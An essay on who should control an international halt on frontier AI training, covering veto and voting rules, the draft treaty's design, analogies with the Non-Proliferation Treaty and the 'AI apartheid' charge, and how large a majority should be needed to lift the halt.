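Aarne and Petrie propose pairing each AI chip with a tamper-resistant processor that enforces rules on how people may use the chip. States could change the rules by sending the processor an update with the right digital signatures. In the simplest version, the approvers are a few major states or groups of states, and all of them must sign. Each update expires after perhaps three months, and the chip then locks unless it receives a new update or enough approvers extend the old one. The extension stops one approver from shutting down everyone's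 chips by refusing to sign.

The alternative that Aarne and Petrie discuss is a vote in which a change needs k of the n votes, and states could have different numbers of votes. A state can block a change by itself if the other states have fewer than k votes between them, so it needs at least n − k + 1. (Aarne and Petrie say n − k, which is one too few.) They expect any major state to demand enough votes to block a change alone, because otherwise other states could together slow down the chips it relies on or force it to share its technology.

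But a state can have a veto without having control. Suppose there are 100 votes and a change needs 71, so 30 votes are enough to block it. If the United States and China have 30 votes each and all other members share 40, either power can block a change alone. To pass a change, the two together need 11 more votes from the other members, who can stop them if at least 30 of their 40 votes go against it. This arrangement meets the frontier states' demand that nobody outvote them, but prevents them from changing the limits on their own.

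Aarne and Petrie similarly propose that smaller states could act together as one approver, which would give them a reason to cooperate. The members would still have to decide whether to divide their votes by population, by state or in some other way.

There are reasonable objections to adding a third veto. Agreement takes longer with more approvers, and because each can block a new restriction, the rules can be no stricter than the most risk-tolerant one will accept. This could be disastrous if researchers discovered a cheap way to train dangerous systems and one approver refused to close the gap. Both drafts partly address this by letting the Director-General tighten the limits for thirty days without anyone's approval. Speed matters much less for loosening them. If the world waits an extra six months to raise a limit, it loses the benefits for that time, and some people may die as a result,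 but it can still raise the limit later.

It also matters who claims that frontier states will refuse to be outvoted. The philosopher G. A. Cohen discussed a similar case in his lecture *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1991). In the argument he considers, parents should get their child back, a kidnapper will return the child only if they pay him, and so they should pay. The argument may be sound, and a friend could urge it on the parents. But the kidnapper cannot use it to justify himself, because he is the one choosing to hold the child until they pay. A Nigerian minister could likewise tell her colleagues that a halt run by two powers is the best they can get. An American official who says that America will accept nothing else is reporting his own government's decision, and he still has to give the minister a reason for it.

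The official might fear that a majority would use its votes to seize American technology rather than to keep people safe, the danger Aarne and Petrie describe. That fear would justify a veto over rules that single out one country, or perhaps over any new restriction. It is a much weaker reason for denying other countries a say when the United States wants to loosen the rules.

### Special responsibilities

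Powerful states can also claim a duty to lead. In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), the theorist Hedley Bull argued that a strong country is a great power only if other states recognise that it has special rights and duties in managing the affairs of them all. The great powers keep order partly by managing their relations with each other, and smaller states benefit from this though they have little part in it. The relationship between Washington and Beijing is likely to determine whether a halt survives, so Bull's account supports giving them a large role.

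But Bull thought the great powers' role depended on other states continuing to accept it. He warned that the great powers could not spell out their privileges too formally, because other states believe in the equality of states. They also had to meet some of the demands for change and avoid causing conspicuous disorder. Article III does spell out the privileges, and the two states that receive them, the United States and China, are home to the companies that created the danger. Other governments might still accept the arrangement if the two ran the halt well, but on Bull's account they would have reasons to share power with other important states.

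Mlada Bukovansky and five co-authors develop the idea in *Special Responsibilities* (2012), a study of nuclear weapons, climate change and global finance. They see special responsibilities as a way to deal with problems that neither formal equality of states nor power alone can solve. More capable states take on more of the work, but they have to negotiate their responsibilities with other states and are accountable to those states for meeting them.

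On this account, capability is a good reason to assign duties. The United States and China should pay more of the cost of a halt, accept the most intrusive inspections and use their intelligence services to find hidden chips. They need some authority to do these things, but not sole authority over how much risk everyone else must live with. Similarly, rich countries have larger duties to cut greenhouse gases because they emitted more in the past and can afford more now, but hardly anyone thinks they alone should therefore choose how warm the planet gets.

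The states that carry out a halt may deserve some extra influence over how they do so. If a majority of countries could order the American air force to bomb a data centre, they would be voting to risk other people's lives and invite retaliation against another country. A state asked to do the fighting should be able to refuse. This right comes from the burden a particular order would place on the state, so Portugal would have it too if it were asked to send pilots.

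### Why other states would join

Scher and colleagues expect nearly all countries to join once the United States and China have. They think most governments will sign as they come to understand the risk. Security guarantees or access to AI infrastructure might attract others, and economic sanctions could persuade those that held out. If they are right, the two powers could point to almost two hundred signatures as proof that the rest of the world had accepted their leadership.

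In *Ruling the World* (2000), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber argued that states can join an international institution voluntarily and still end up worse off than before, contrary to what theorists often assume. In his account, powerful states can go ahead without the others and thereby remove the status quo. The others must then choose between joining and being left out, and they may join even though they would have preferred that the institution had never existed. In one of his main examples, Mexico's government would have preferred things as they were before the United States and Canada agreed on free trade in 1988. After that agreement, it feared losing trade and investment, so it sought the deal that became NAFTA.

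The draft treaty would put other states in a similar position. Only parties could own or operate large clusters of AI chips, or the factories that make such chips, while countries outside the agreement would face export controls and perhaps sanctions. They would also have to obey the ban in practice, because the parties could attack a project that broke it. Suppose a state without frontier AI values its options like this:

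| Option | If it doubts the danger | If it fears the danger |
|---|---|---|
| No halt | 5 | 1 |
| Halt, as an outsider | 2 | 2 |
| Halt, as a member without a vote | 4 | 4 |
| Halt, as a member with a share of the votes | 5 | 5 |

The state joins whether it doubts the danger or fears it, because joining is worth 4 to it and staying out is worth 2. Compared with having no halt, it loses 1 if it doubts the danger, as Gruber's argument predicts, and gains 3 if it fears the danger. Because it signs either way, the number of signatures doesn't show how many countries the halt has benefited.

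Gruber's argument therefore counts less against the halt itself than against inferring consent from membership. If an unrestrained race is as dangerous as supporters of a halt believe, the two powers would be removing a status quo that nobody should want to keep. But in both columns the state would have preferred a share of the votes, and its decision to join does not show whether it was fair to deny it one. It would be more revealing to let other countries choose between several voting rules before the two powers imposed any penalties for staying out.

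### The spread of capability

If the United States and China deserve special votes because only they can build the most dangerous systems, that reason holds only until other states can build them too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI system to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 3⁴ = 81 in four years, so a system that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, barely above the level at which the draft starts to require monitoring.

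The draft lets people run up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. At half their maximum speed, those chips would take about four years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. After four years of threefold annual gains in training efficiency, the same chips could train an equally capable system in 18 days. Almost any government could afford such a cluster, and so could many universities and criminal gangs.

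These numbers are uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computation required halves roughly every eight months, with a range of about 5 to 14. After four years, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would still take about 9 × 10²² at the slow end of that range, but only 1.3 × 10²¹ at the fast end, well below the level for monitoring. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the past gain came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run, and that small models have improved far more slowly than earlier estimates implied. If this is right, a state that could carry out only small runs would catch up more slowly than the threefold figure suggests.

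A successful halt would also slow the trend, since the draft bans research on better training methods. The arithmetic therefore applies mainly if that ban fails or comes late. But a research ban is harder to verify than a limit on large data centres, and the draft exempts many narrower uses of AI whose developers might discover something general by accident. It would be unwise to design a council assuming that nobody else will ever catch up.

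The United States and China will probably still have the most chips and so remain ahead, but the danger of a system depends on what it can do, regardless of who is ahead. If a system trained with a certain amount of skill and computation could escape human control, the fiftieth country able to build it would be as much of a threat as the first. A rule that gave a veto to every state able to build such a system might start with two vetoes and end with fifty. If the treaty limited vetoes to the original two states, it would reward them for having been first.

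Giving votes for capability also encourages states to acquire it. A government that wanted a seat would have a reason to collect chips and train researchers, and one that already had a seat would have a reason not to fall behind. A halt is supposed to weaken these incentives. A treaty could avoid the problem by fixing the list of privileged states at signing, but the list would gradually stop matching states' actual capabilities, which were supposed to justify it.

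The spread of AI capability could also weaken the treaty. In rare cases, international law allows a state to leave a treaty after a fundamental and unforeseen change in the circumstances on which its consent depended. Finke thinks a likely example would be a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of overtaking its members. So countries that seem too weak to need a vote when the halt begins might later give the United States or China grounds to abandon it. This is a practical reason to bring them in early, on terms they will want to keep once they are stronger.

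Such terms can be slow to change, as they have been on the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Mayhew reports that members agreed in 1984 to an amendment reserving a seat for China, and that it took effect in 1990. States that must be elected to the Board have waited much longer. Members adopted an amendment in 1999, after 22 years of talks about how to divide the elected seats among regions, and it had still not come into force in 2026. If a halt has to begin with special votes for the frontier states, the treaty could make those votes expire after a few years unless the other members agreed to renew them.

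## The charge of AI apartheid and the nuclear precedent

Governments without a vote on a halt might call it AI apartheid, after the system of white minority rule in South Africa that ended in 1994. The phrase does not yet seem to be prominent in the debate over halting AI. (Amnesty International's 2023 report *Automated Apartheid* is about Israel's use of facial recognition on Palestinians.) The most similar phrase is "nuclear apartheid", which Indian officials and others used in the 1990s to condemn a treaty that let five states keep nuclear weapons and required its other members to do without them.

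### Existing complaints about AI

People who object to how AI is distributed globally speak more often of colonialism, monopoly or exclusion than of apartheid, and they mean several things by these terms.

Some critics object to who writes the rules for AI. Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, contrasts the "inclusive" governance that Northern institutions promote with the concerns of scholars and practitioners aligned with the Global South (broadly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). Those concerns include monopolies over infrastructure and regulation. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that Western states and companies dominate the frameworks for governing AI and often sideline the priorities of the countries where most people live.

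Others object to who does the work and who gets the profit. E-International Relations' *Tech Imperialism Reloaded* (2025) uses "AI colonialism" to describe an industry that pays some data workers in Kenya, India and the Philippines as little as $1.50 an hour and relies on cobalt from dangerous Congolese mines. The Diplomatic Insight's *The Structural Exclusion of Global South from AI Governance* compares exclusion from AI with the distribution of Covid-19 vaccines, when a shared danger did not lead to equal protection.

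A third complaint is about chips and computing power, which a report from Fudan University in Shanghai calls "gatekeepers". Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026) warns that without deliberate action the divide could harden into structural inequality. China is one of the two states that would run a halt under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, but its premier, Li Qiang, said in July 2025 that AI might become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

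A halt would not raise a Kenyan data worker's wages, and might put her out of work. A government that wants more chips could find them harder to get. The Fudan report classes most members of the African Union as "development-first", and such governments may care more about getting AI than about voting on its limits. A halt would also make the complaint about who writes the rules more serious, because those rules would cover a risk to everyone's life.

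### India's argument

The phrase "nuclear apartheid" has been used to criticise the treatment of Pakistan as well as India. In February 1998 The Christian Science Monitor's *Dispel South Asia's Nuclear Cloud* accused the United States of a form of it for imposing economic and military sanctions over Pakistan's nuclear ambitions. India carried out five nuclear tests that May. Three weeks later, a newspaper in New Zealand published *How Asian tests reveal 'nuclear apartheid'* (1998) by the sociologist Ravi Palat. That autumn Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, made the best-known version of the charge.

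Singh (1998), in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, started from the premise that all nations' security interests are equal and legitimate. The five recognised nuclear powers said they needed nuclear weapons for their security, and Singh asked why deterrence would not work for India if it worked for them. He argued that they could give up their weapons or accept that others might have them, but could not consistently keep theirs and forbid India's. He added that many countries without nuclear weapons were protected by an ally that had them, and that only Africa and southern Asia were outside this arrangement. He called this difference in standards of security apartheid.

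Singh's argument exposes a real inconsistency, but it does not show that India should have resolved it by building weapons. It equally supports universal disarmament, which Singh also favoured. His premise also justified Pakistan's weapons, tested a fortnight after India's, as much as India's own, yet he counted China's help to the Pakistani programme among India's grievances. An Indian opponent of the tests wrote in Himal Southasian that India was militarily more secure than it had been ten years earlier, and dismissed the fight against nuclear apartheid as an apologists' excuse for the bomb.

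### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The treaty Singh attacked dates from 1968. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China qualified because it first tested in 1964. India did not test until 1974, so it can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state and would have to disarm.

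Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and must accept inspections of their nuclear material. The five nuclear-weapon states have no duty to accept inspections. In return for the non-nuclear-weapon states' commitments, Article IV recognises every party's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and requires parties to share equipment and knowledge for it. Article VI obliges each party to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline.

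How well the five have kept this promise depends on which years are compared. Malaysia's delegate complained in 1995 that they had about 41,000 warheads, slightly more than the roughly 39,000 they had in 1970. That comparison leaves out a peak of roughly 70,000 in the 1980s. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that put the total at 12,241 in January 2025, including the warheads of four states that the treaty does not recognise as nuclear powers. The counts may not be fully comparable, but they suggest a fall of about 70% since 1995. The nuclear powers can also stop disarming when they like. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 without a successor.

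States that were not seeking nuclear weapons also criticized the bargain. The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty in 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. According to the IAEA's list of the votes, India abstained, and Tanzania and Zambia voted against it. Tanzania did not join until 1991. Its delegate later said it had stayed out because the treaty was discriminatory, not because it wanted to build the bomb.

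### The extension of 1995

The treaty had an initial term of 25 years, after which a conference would decide by simple majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. Each party had one vote and none had a veto, so the states without nuclear weapons could have made the nuclear powers seek their approval to renew it at regular intervals.

They gave this up in 1995. The United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) shows that 111 parties sponsored a Canadian proposal to extend the treaty indefinitely. Indonesia, Malaysia and a dozen others proposed 25-year periods that could follow one another without limit, with the next decision due in 2020. The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, said that a majority supported indefinite extension and asked whether anyone objected to adopting it without a vote. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament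 group, he got the parties to agree by consensus that there was a majority.

Malaysia immediately denied that the extension itself had consensus, and said a secret ballot would have turned out differently. The United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 18th Meeting* (1995) records Iraq's complaint that afternoon of "unprecedented pressure tactics". Iraq was not a neutral witness, since it had run a secret weapons programme while a party to the treaty. Malaysia's point about the ballot deserves more weight, because a government that depends on American aid or protection may vote differently when Washington can see its vote.

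Still, 111 sponsors is a large number, and many of them had a good reason. A country without nuclear weapons is safer if its neighbours have none either, and it might reasonably have feared that a treaty with an expiry date would encourage those neighbours to keep open the option of building their own.

The majority also asked for something in return. Alongside the extension, the conference adopted a stronger review process and a set of disarmament principles. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995* describes these, together with a resolution on the Middle East, as a package. The promises included completing a treaty by 1996 to ban all nuclear tests. Negotiators finished it on time, but it is still not in force because several states that must ratify it, including the United States, China and India, have not done so.

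Belize's delegate described the nuclear powers as trustees of the world's security, and said the other parties could revoke the trust if the trustees broke its terms. The treaty provides no way to do this. Individual parties can leave, but an amendment can pass only if all five nuclear powers and every party on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency vote for it, which gives some non-nuclear states a veto too. Review conferences work by consensus, and AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that the one held in May was the third in a row to end without a final document. Any party can block a final document, but the dissatisfied parties gain nothing by doing so because the treaty continues unchanged.

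This history is a warning for states that accept a temporary inequality in a halt. The non-nuclear-weapon states held real power on only one date, and they traded that power for commitments they could not enforce.

### Four tests

The charge of apartheid combines four claims: an arrangement puts states into fixed classes, past power determined each state's class, the classes have unequal rights, and the lower class never agreed to the terms. Each can be true without the others. For example, only qualified doctors may prescribe certain drugs, but hardly anyone objects to this inequality, because people can train to become doctors and the rule protects them as patients.

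| Claim | Non-Proliferation Treaty | US diffusion rule | Halt run by two powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed classes | Yes | Partly | Yes, unless the two admit others |
| Past power set the classes | Yes | Mainly alliances did | Yes |
| Unequal rights | To possess weapons | To buy chips | To decide, and to use what each already has |
| No consent | Partly true | True | True of outsiders, partly true of members |

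The Non-Proliferation Treaty fits the first two claims almost perfectly. Its classes depend on a historical fact, so no state can move up by becoming more responsible, and on a literal reading none can move down by disarming. Articles I to III also give the classes unequal rights. The claim about consent is the weakest part of the charge, since nearly every state chose to join and India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out. Staying out had consequences, including restrictions on nuclear trade. Parties that opposed the treaty's indefinite extension had to accept it or withdraw, but they had joined under a rule that let a majority decide. Black South Africans, by contrast, never had a vote on apartheid and could not withdraw from it.

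### The diffusion rule of January 2025

The United States nearly set up formal classes of countries for AI in the last days of the Biden administration. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export-control rule, sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy advanced American AI chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. More than a hundred countries in between, from India and Brazil to Switzerland and Portugal, would each have had a quota of roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, though approved companies could get more.

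The United States and the eighteen allies have about a billion people, or one in eight worldwide. The rule gave every state in the middle tier the same basic quota, so the number of chips per person varied widely. Portugal's quota came to one chip for about every 200 inhabitants, and India's to one for every 29,000.

These classes were less rigid than the nuclear treaty's, since a government in the middle tier could double its quota by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls. The tiers mostly reflected how far Washington trusted a government. They did not follow race, wealth or old imperial rank; Switzerland and Portugal, for example, were both in the middle tier.

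The rule did much worse on consent. The US government wrote it alone, for countries that had no vote on it. The rule would also have regulated trade between other countries, because American export controls apply to chips that Taiwanese factories make with American technology. If it had covered only goods made in America, a defender could fairly say that a seller is free to choose its customers.

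In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". So even the American government came to see the ranking as an insult to avoid. But the countries concerned had no more formal say in rescinding the rule than in creating it, and Washington could bring back a similar one.

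### What is different about a halt

A halt based on the draft by Scher and colleagues would bind the United States and China too. American companies would face the same training limit as Nigerian ones, 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors would spend much of their time in American and Chinese data centres because most of the chips are there. In this respect the halt would resemble the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, which Singh praised for forbidding the same things to every party. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, allows five states to go on making weapons that the others must forgo.

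This difference removes Singh's best argument. The United States could not tell India that larger training runs were safe in American hands and dangerous in Indian ones, because it would have given them up itself.

Some inequality would remain. Two governments would choose when the ban ends, and the rest of the world would live with the result. States would also enter the halt with unequal resources. The draft lets people keep using existing models, including those too large for anyone to train again. A company that trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP before the halt could go on selling access to it, while a newcomer could train a model with only a hundredth as much computation. This resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date of 1 January 1967, but applies to models. Countries with large stocks of chips could also keep running them for permitted purposes, and if the halt slowed chip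 production, other countries would find it harder to catch up.

How serious this advantage is depends on what the existing models can do. If they mainly write software and summarise documents, the advantage is commercial, and customers elsewhere can buy the service. If they can also break into another country's computer networks, the halt leaves the models' owners with a weapon that other states are forbidden to build. Giving everyone access to the models on equal terms would address the commercial advantage, but sharing the weapon would make everyone less safe.

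A halt might also preserve the ranking of states in AI. A country two years behind the United States when training stops may still be two years behind when it resumes, or further behind if its researchers have emigrated or changed careers. But the gap might also have grown without a halt, so it is unclear whether the halt would have left that country worse off.

Singh's other remedy, equal rights to build, would be a poor one for AI. With nuclear weapons, one can at least argue that a second country's arsenal makes the first country more careful, but a second AI project does not restrain a system that has escaped from the first. Suppose, for illustration, that each project that trains systems beyond the limit has an independent 5% chance of causing a global catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% with two projects and about 40% with ten. A government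 that objected to its exclusion and then used an equal right to build would therefore increase the danger to its own people. The remedy for unequal votes on the limit is to distribute the votes better, which does not require giving anyone an equal right to exceed the limit.

A halt run by two powers is hardest to defend on consent, because those powers could pressure other countries to join and use force against any that stayed out and broke the ban. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is milder, since it gives its parties no right to bomb a state that stays outside it. A halt's rules about what states may do could therefore be fairer than the treaty's but have less consent behind them.

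### Whether the word is fair

Apartheid was a crime against people. The South African government classified everyone by race, denied most of the population a vote, and drove millions from their homes. Germany and Japan belong to the lower class of states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it would be absurd to call their citizens victims of anything similar. A critic can reasonably say that using the word for voting rights in a treaty trivialises what black South Africans suffered. The word is also legally inaccurate, because the 1973 UN convention on the crime of apartheid concerns inhuman acts that one racial group commits to dominate another, while the purpose of a halt would be to prevent a catastrophe.

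People who use the word "apartheid" usually reply that they are comparing structures, not degrees of cruelty. South Africans have used it this way too. In 2021 President Cyril Ramaphosa wrote that vaccinating rich populations while people in poorer countries died waiting would amount to "vaccine apartheid". Those who use the word can also point out that colonial rule is part of the reason some countries are now rich enough to build advanced technology and others are not.

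The reply shows that the comparison can be serious, but the word "apartheid" can still mislead. The political scientist Shampa Biswas argued in 2001 that talk of nuclear apartheid drew attention to a real racial hierarchy in world politics, but also helped a Hindu nationalist government obscure exclusions inside India. Taken literally, the phrase also fits South Africa's own record poorly, because the apartheid government voted for the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, built six nuclear weapons in secret, and dismantled them shortly before majority rule.

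Applied to a halt, "apartheid" also suggests that the frontier states would keep the forbidden activity for themselves, when they would be giving it up. "Unequal control" is less vivid but more accurate. Still, an American or Chinese official who objected to the word "apartheid" would have to explain why two governments should decide for everyone.

### The nuclear ban treaty

Governments without nuclear weapons eventually tried to act without the states that had them. On 7 July 2017 a United Nations conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, with Singapore abstaining. The treaty forbids its parties to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, and gives no state special status. A nuclear-armed state may join if it agrees to eliminate its arsenal.

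None has joined, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026). On the day of the vote, the United States, Britain and France announced that they did not intend ever to join. When the treaty's first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, it had 75 parties and another 26 signatories, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). That is well short of the 122 governments that voted for the text. Voting for it carried little risk, whereas ratification binds a government and may annoy a powerful ally.

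The nuclear weapons ban is often described as the will of the majority against a few, which is true if one counts states. But about 46% of humanity lives in the nine nuclear-armed states, which include India, China, the United States and Pakistan, so a treaty without them needs nearly all the other countries before its members contain most of the world's people. A similar treaty on AI without the United States and China would start from a stronger position, because about four-fifths of the world's people live in other countries.

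Defenders of the ban do not claim it has disarmed anyone. Vietnam's state news agency, VNA, describes it in *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* as the first international instrument to prohibit nuclear weapons completely, and stresses its duties to help victims of nuclear testing and use and to clean up contaminated land. The parties are also discussing how to verify disarmament, which would be useful if a nuclear-armed state ever wanted to join. Campaigners hope the ban will make nuclear weapons shameful, as earlier treaties did for landmines and chemical weapons, and that banks and voters will press governments that keep them.

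Some of this is real, especially for people who live near former test sites. So far there is little evidence for the larger hope. The president of the General Assembly told the review conference that the world still has more than 12,000 warheads and that the number is likely to grow. It might have grown faster without the treaty, but nobody can observe that. The United States and Russia, which owned most of the weapons, made the large reductions since the 1980s, mostly before the ban existed.

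The nuclear ban is good evidence that the exposed states could write an AI halt treaty without the capable ones, and that such a treaty would not by itself stop what the capable states are doing. Stigma also works slowly. Campaigners against nuclear weapons have had eighty years to build it, and no country has used the weapons in war since 1945. If advanced AI is as dangerous as supporters of a halt believe, a treaty that took until 2050 to make reckless training disreputable could be too slow.

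The comparison may be too pessimistic in one respect. The main nuclear powers can maintain their arsenals without help from the states that signed the ban, but frontier AI depends on Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and Korean memory chips. If those suppliers joined the exposed states, a treaty could restrict training even without American or Chinese consent. The 2017 vote suggests how difficult it would be to recruit them. The Netherlands cast the only vote against the ban, saying the text was incompatible with its NATO obligations. Taiwan and South Korea depend even more on American protection, so the states with the most leverage over AI are among those with the most to lose by using it against Washington.

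## Who must consent before a halt is lifted

States without frontier AI may be unable to start a halt, but they could still have a say in ending one. Treaties are already harder to end than to begin in one respect: any two states can conclude one, but Finke points out that under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty ends either as its own text provides or "by consent of all the parties". If a halt treaty didn't say how it ends, all its members would have to agree to terminate it. But the members in Finke's scenario, the NATO states and China, contain less than a third of the world's people. They could end the halt without the consent of everyone else, who would face the same danger once training resumed.

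### Consent to an imposed risk

Lifting a halt would endanger people who have not consented. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that people have a presumptive right not to be exposed to risk by others. Without exceptions, this right would forbid almost everything, because even driving to work or running a chemical plant endangers somebody who has not agreed. Hansson therefore made an exception for cases where the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger pedestrians, but most pedestrians also ride in cars and buses and eat food that lorries deliver.

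A halt that two governments lift on their own does not fit easily into such a system. A farmer in Nigeria would bear the same danger as an investor in California, probably for much less benefit, and she imposes no comparable danger on the investor. The two governments could improve her terms, for instance by promising cheap access to any medicine that the new AI systems helped to discover. Whether she then benefited from the bargain would depend on how likely a catastrophe was, and governments that expect to gain from lifting the halt are poor judges of that on her behalf.

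Doctors deal with this problem by asking the patient for consent. Hansson argued in *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006) that this practice transfers badly to projects that affect whole groups. A patient can veto her own operation, but it isn't realistic to give a veto to everyone affected by a new bridge or factory. Hansson also objected that informed consent only lets people accept or refuse a plan somebody else has drawn up, when they should help draw it up.

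This leaves the farmer with a claim to take part in a collective decision, which is much weaker than a veto. It doesn't yet follow that lifting a halt should need a larger majority than keeping it. The usual reason for requiring one is that lifting the halt could do irreversible harm, but delay is also irreversible for the people who will die waiting.

### What waiting costs

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that a safe superintelligence could cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who can have a risky operation now or live with a smaller risk that adds up every day.

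His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07% a year, they could expect about 1,400. Let p be the probability that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Building it now then lengthens the average life if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any p below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the defeat of ageing. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

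This calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it, and most people who propose a halt want neither. When Bostrom lets the launch date vary, the best delay is usually under ten years, and longer only if the danger starts very high and safety research reduces it slowly. The best delay also tends to lengthen if people care less about distant years, or value an extra century less than the decades they already expect to live. Finke's five-year halt would fit this range, but the halt of several decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind would fit only the most pessimistic assumptions.

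At the present rate, about 62 million people die each year, or about 0.75% of everyone now alive. An extremely generous assumption is that lifting the halt would save them all. On that assumption, if only existing people count and their lives count equally, extending the halt by a year is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least about 0.75 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 20% can easily imagine a year of research lowering it that much, but someone who puts it at 0.5% cannot, because the whole risk is smaller than the reduction required.

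Under many of his assumptions, Bostrom favors building the system quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, with a burst of progress over weeks or months and fairly fast progress for perhaps another year. This is a serious objection to a halt on training, because such a halt would limit researchers to weaker systems. But a company or government that held the finished system could deploy it at any moment, and other countries could do little to stop it while they deliberated. Anyone who wants the world's consent therefore has to seek it before the system is finished.

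Asking more people would not necessarily produce a more cautious answer. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose. Poor countries have younger populations, but he thinks people there can still expect to die sooner, on average, than people in rich countries. A Nigerian farmer may therefore have better reasons than a Californian investor to want the halt lifted, provided the benefits would reach her.

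Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist, and he notes that very long delays can in theory be right if future generations count. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic objected that ordinary people also want their children to live happily and the world not to end. The reply accepted this but pointed out that people want their parents to live happily too, which favours moving faster. No similar wish offsets the hope that the world will go on. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and has less time to wait than most people, so his narrow self-interest seems to favour the speed he opposes. Bostrom allows that people's opinions can differ from their self-interest in this way, and says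 that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

He also lists ways a pause could do harm, two of which concern how it ends. A temporary pause might become a permanent ban, or chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that lifting it released several years of progress at once. A rule that makes lifting very difficult increases the risk of a permanent ban, while raising the limit in small steps reduces the risk of a sudden jump.

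The comparison with surgery is flawed because a heart patient risks only his own life, whereas an 80-year-old who wanted to gamble on superintelligence would also be risking the life of a healthy 20-year-old. Any decision to lift a halt therefore needs a rule for combining their wishes.

### How large a majority

Suppose that a share x of people would each gain g if the halt were lifted, and that the rest would each lose l. The total gain is positive only if xg is greater than (1 − x)l, which is to say if

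x > l / (g + l).

If each loser loses four times as much as each winner gains, lifting the halt does more good than harm only when more than 80% of people are winners.

| Each loser's loss compared with each winner's gain | Share of people who must gain |
|---|---|
| A quarter as large | More than 20% |
| Equal | More than 50% |
| Twice as large | More than 67% |
| Three times as large | More than 75% |
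| Four times as large | More than 80% |
| Nine times as large | More than 90% |

A treaty could therefore give everyone an equal vote and require a large majority, instead of giving more votes to people with more at stake. The parties would have to estimate only one ratio, and they could set it years before the vote, when nobody knew exactly which outcome it would favour.

The formula doesn't always favour caution, as the first row of the table shows. In the earlier example, Ruth would gain 7 from lifting the halt, while Omar and Lin would lose 3 each. The required share is 3/(7 + 3), or 30%, so Ruth, who is a third of the voters, could lift the halt alone. The case for an 80% majority therefore needs a further premise, either that losses from lifting are usually larger than gains or that they should count for more.

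Many people would accept the second version. They think poisoning a stranger is much worse than failing to buy him medicine, and lifting a halt is more like poisoning than keeping one is. If Omar's and Lin's losses counted four times as much, they would be 12 each, and lifting the halt would need more than 12/19 of the votes, or 63%. Nobody can prove that four is the right multiple, but governments could at least debate it openly. The majority they chose would show how much worse they think it is to impose a danger than to withhold a benefit.

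Disagreement about the facts is harder to deal with. The derivation assumes that some people would actually gain and others would actually lose. If superintelligence would either save everyone or kill everyone, people would all gain or lose together, and they disagree only about which will happen. The formula then applies to the probability of success. Bostrom's average person has 40 years to lose and 1,360 to gain, so the gamble is worth taking if the chance of success is above 40/1,400, or about 3%. This is the same as the 97% limit on the chance of failure.

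Even if 80 per cent of voters expect success, they could all be wrong, especially if they relied on the same few companies for information. A large majority is good evidence that people accept a risk, but much weaker evidence that the risk is small. This is a reason to require a separate expert judgement about safety as well as a vote.

### A voting rule for dimming the sun

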